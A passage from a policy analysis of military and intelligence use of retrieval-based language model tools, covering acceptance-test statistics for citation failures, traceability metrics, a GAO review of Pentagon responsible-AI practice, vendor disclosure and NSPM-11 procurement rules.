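| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

A vendor whose system is twice as good as the contract requires would therefore fail the shortest test more than three times out of four. At ten minutes per answer, scoring takes about 129 hours for the longest test and about 50 for the shortest. The extra 79 hours are a small amount of work for a tool that many headquarters will use.

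These figures assume that failures are independent. Suppose the 300 questions come from 30 files, ten from each, and the system gets either everything or nothing right about a file. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 9.5%. Scorers may also miss failures. If they notice only 80% of them, a measured limit of 1% means a true limit of about 1.25%.

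A system can also pass by chance if it is tested repeatedly. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of answering 300 questions without a failure. If the vendor released a new version every month without improving this rate, there would be about an even chance that at least one version passed within 14 months. Testers should use new questions for each attempt and publish the failed attempts along with the pass. A pass applies only to the version tested.

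### Proposed measures and the lack of thresholds

Perry proposes an Attribution Traceability Score as one of 22 measures for judging language models for military use. He gives it a weight of 1.3, where his weights range from 0.8 for privacy to 1.5 for two measures of factual accuracy. Many of the measures come from TrustLLM, an existing set of tests, but he lists the traceability score only as a proposal and calls for more research on it. He describes practical tools for measuring transparency and accountability as "conspicuously underdeveloped".

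His weights add up to 26.9, so in a weighted average traceability would count for less than 5% of the total. A model that scored 100 on everything else and zero on traceability would still get 95. Such an average may help a buyer compare models, but traceability can only be a requirement if it has its own minimum score.

In their intelligence case for RAG systems, Charnetzki and Pomales rated poor output that nobody detects as the highest hazard. This hazard depends on the users as well as the software, so testing the software alone cannot measure it. Testers would have to give officers answers with planted errors, such as one that counts R3 as a second source, and see how many they catch. The headquarters should then compare its threshold with the share of answers that contain an undetected error, not with the system's error rate.

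No armed force appears to have published a numerical threshold for traceability or citation support. The American, British and NATO principles contain none, and neither does ICD 505. An American statute on the intelligence agencies' use of AI (text on Congress.wiki) requires standards for testing models in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for transparency and accountability across common uses. Its examples are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, where scorers can compare an output with a reference translation or a labelled image. The list is open to additions but does not include answering questions from retrieved reports.

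### The GAO's review of responsible AI

A GAO review published on 14 October 2026 is the best public evidence on whether the US Defense Department follows its own five principles, which include traceability. The review, which a Senate committee report had called for, covers how the department applies those principles through the six tenets it set out in 2021.

The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, the ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, two of which are intelligence agencies. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to the summer of 2025 and gives these results:

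- All ten had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.
- Four answered that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.

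Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that has only a prototype may reasonably not know who will monitor the finished system. A lack of requirements based on the tenets is harder to excuse, because testers later check the system against its requirements.

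Two of the written responses bear more directly on traceability, if Bot Mutiny describes them accurately. The Marine Corps reported that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where an officer would have R1 and R2. The Air Force reported that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A project team cannot meet the 2020 principle of traceability for a model whose vendor withholds this information.

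The GAO warns that its ten cases cannot show how common such problems are among the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026. Even if it had picked the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Officials also reported on their own projects, so the results may be too favorable. The published figures cover procedures, so they do not show whether anyone could trace a particular output.

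Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division of the department's central AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 implementation plan were still incomplete. The office, which reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, now reports to a lower-ranking official, the under secretary for research and engineering.

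The working council through which the services share methods did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told the GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the problems the council could resolve include differing interpretations of the guidance. Such differences are likely as long as "appropriate" and "relevant" have no agreed meaning.

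The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. That was only eight days after publication, so it is weak evidence of reluctance. Better evidence is that the council still had no charter four years after the Department of Defense told it, in the 2022 plan, to formalise its role through one.

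The GAO cannot compel the department to act. It has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two older recommendations, one of which concerns identifying the staff who work on AI. According to the GAO, the department planned in August 2024 to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026 in response to a related recommendation, but had sent no further information by September 2025.

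The tenets also have little legal force. Czyz described the document that set them out as a memo and "not a department instruction", though project teams understood it to be important. Hegseth sees delay as the greater risk, but Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI, since operators learn a system's limits from testing. The GAO similarly holds that responsible practices speed up adoption. This seems right for the acceptance test above, because 50 to 130 hours of scoring will delay a tool by a few days if several people share the work, and a commander who knows the tool's failure rate can use it with less hesitation.

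### What vendors have to disclose

A headquarters can log prompts and retrieved passages itself, but it depends on the vendor for exact version numbers, notice of updates and documentation of the training data. The statute on Congress.wiki requires ODNI to set minimum documentation requirements for AI that intelligence agencies buy, consistent where necessary with the requirements for AI they develop themselves. ODNI must also specify what documents an auditor should receive, when a model's performance calls for retraining or retiring it, and how to enforce performance objectives by contract. These policies must apply as far as possible to publicly available models on classified systems.

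This gives an intelligence agency a legal basis for writing a failure rate into a contract. But the statute leaves the content to ODNI and does not itself require a vendor to hand over a log or identify a source. Its only specific requirement on training data is to document data that has been synthesised, augmented or filled in.

Less is public about the Defense Department's own terms. When DefenseScoop asked about the department's work with leading AI companies, an official said that the department practises risk management throughout the technology's life cycle, but declined to give details. Outsiders also cannot consult a federal inventory of the department's AI uses, because the GAO notes that the department is exempt from submitting one.

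Good contract terms may not spread even within the department. In a review of federal AI purchases, the GAO found that officials at the department and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons learned, because their policies did not require it. The GAO gave terms on data rights and testing as examples of what they could miss. If one office negotiates access to old model versions, other offices may never learn of it. According to the GAO, the Navy was still waiting in early 2025 for guidance from the department before updating its own rules on buying AI.

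President Trump's NSPM-11 of June 2026 could help headquarters track and test updates to AI systems. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. The rule is probably meant to prevent vendors from interfering with operations, but updates also modify a system. If contracts apply the rule to updates, a headquarters will know the date of each one and can repeat its acceptance test before approving the new version. It would still need a quick procedure for security fixes. The contract would also have to require the vendor to explain what it has changed, because the approval rule does not.

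The details depend on rules that agencies have to write. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) gives 3 October as the deadline for overhauling AI procurement and expects a framework with several vendors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the memorandum's four pillars, including assurance and accountability, will become contract requirements. With several vendors, a common log format would be worth prescribing, because investigators may otherwise have to reconstruct a single answer from records that name versions and settings differently.

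### Waivers and penalties

| Rule | Who can waive it | What happens after a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 206, on sourcing | A deputy to the Director of National Intelligence, on written request for a type of product | ODNI monitors compliance and identifies areas for improvement |
| ICD 505, minimum risk practices | The agency itself, which has to report the waiver within three days | The agency handles it under its own risk management |
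| ICD 505, registry and audits | It contains no waiver procedure | It names no penalty |
| The Defense Department's principles and tenets | Presumably the Barrier Removal Board | The GAO can recommend changes |
| NSPM-11, on vendors that restrict use | The government, within strict limits and for pressing needs | The agency terminates the contract |

Under ICD 505, an agency grants its own waivers from the minimum practices, but the chief AI officer has to share each one with ODNI's civil liberties officer, and the agency has to keep an inventory of its waivers. According to ExecutiveGov, NSPM-11 rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". Most of the minimum practices are based on that memorandum, so it is uncertain which of them an agency would still need a waiver to avoid. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential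 Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the framework published with the old memorandum set out concrete steps for protecting rights, whereas the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to do so.

The heaviest penalty in the table is for companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. Breaking Defense reports that NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with these companies. Agencies can end them "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which needs no fault. A vendor whose chatbot gives a wrong answer, such as citing one source as two, would face a comparable consequence only if its contract included a standard that the chatbot had failed to meet.

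No provision of ICD 505 or the department's principles would automatically withdraw the chatbot after the loss of an aircraft at Site K. ICD 505 requires an intelligence agency to accept reports of inaccurate output and to correct performance outside the expected range, but someone first has to define that range in writing. A contract could set a failure rate of 1%, measured on questions that the agency chooses. It could also keep the last version that passed in use until a new one passes, and require the vendor to pay for repeated tests.
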